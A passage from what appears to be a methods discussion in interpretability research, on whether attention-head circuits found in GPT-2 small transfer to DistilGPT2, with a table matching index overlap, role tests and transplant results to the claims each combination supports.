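Partial evidence is often too weak to support any claim. When Huang repeated the search for copying heads on DistilGPT2, the top five were L0.H1, L0.H7, L0.H9, L3.H2 and L5.H0. L0.H7 is also on the list for GPT-2 small, and so is head 0 of the final layer, which is L11.H0 in that model and L5.H0 in the six-layer DistilGPT2. Huang describes the two models' indices as different and draws no conclusion about shared roles. Developers often build distilled models from some of the original's layers, so the matching heads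 could share roles. But given how many heads each list has in the first and last layers, two or more matches would occur by chance about one time in six. Finding out whether the roles are shared would require role tests on the two heads and a transplant.

In the table below, "above chance" means more overlap than between layer-matched random lists, judged relative to how consistent each search's results are across repeated runs. A transplant "works" if it recovers most of the native circuit's faithfulness and clearly beats both the random circuits and the circuit for another task, using thresholds set in advance. None of these results alone supports the claim that two models use the same algorithm, which also requires intervening on the intermediate steps.

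| Native circuit in the target | Index overlap | Roles | Transplanted circuit | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Above chance | Match | Works | The circuit transferred at the same head indices |
| Found | Above chance | Match for the shared heads | Works partly | Part of the circuit transferred, and the target model also uses other heads |
| Found | Above chance | Not tested | Works | The old heads are enough for the behaviour, but their roles are unknown |
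| Found | Above chance | Not tested | Fails | No verdict until researchers have checked the prompts, the code and the missing components |
| Found | At chance | Not tested | Works | The old heads can do the task, and the model may have several circuits for it |
| Found | At chance | Match | Fails | The same roles occur at different addresses |
| Found | At chance | Not tested | Fails unchanged, works after a learned translation | The components correspond in a way that researchers can learn, but their roles are unknown |
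| Found | At chance | Tested thoroughly, no match | Fails | The known circuit did not transfer |
| Not found | Not meaningful | Not tested | Clearly beats both controls | The old heads are useful, and the fresh search probably missed them |
| Not found | Not meaningful | Not tested | No better than the controls | No verdict |
| Found or not found | Any | Not tested | No better than the circuit for another task | No verdict on a circuit specific to this behaviour |
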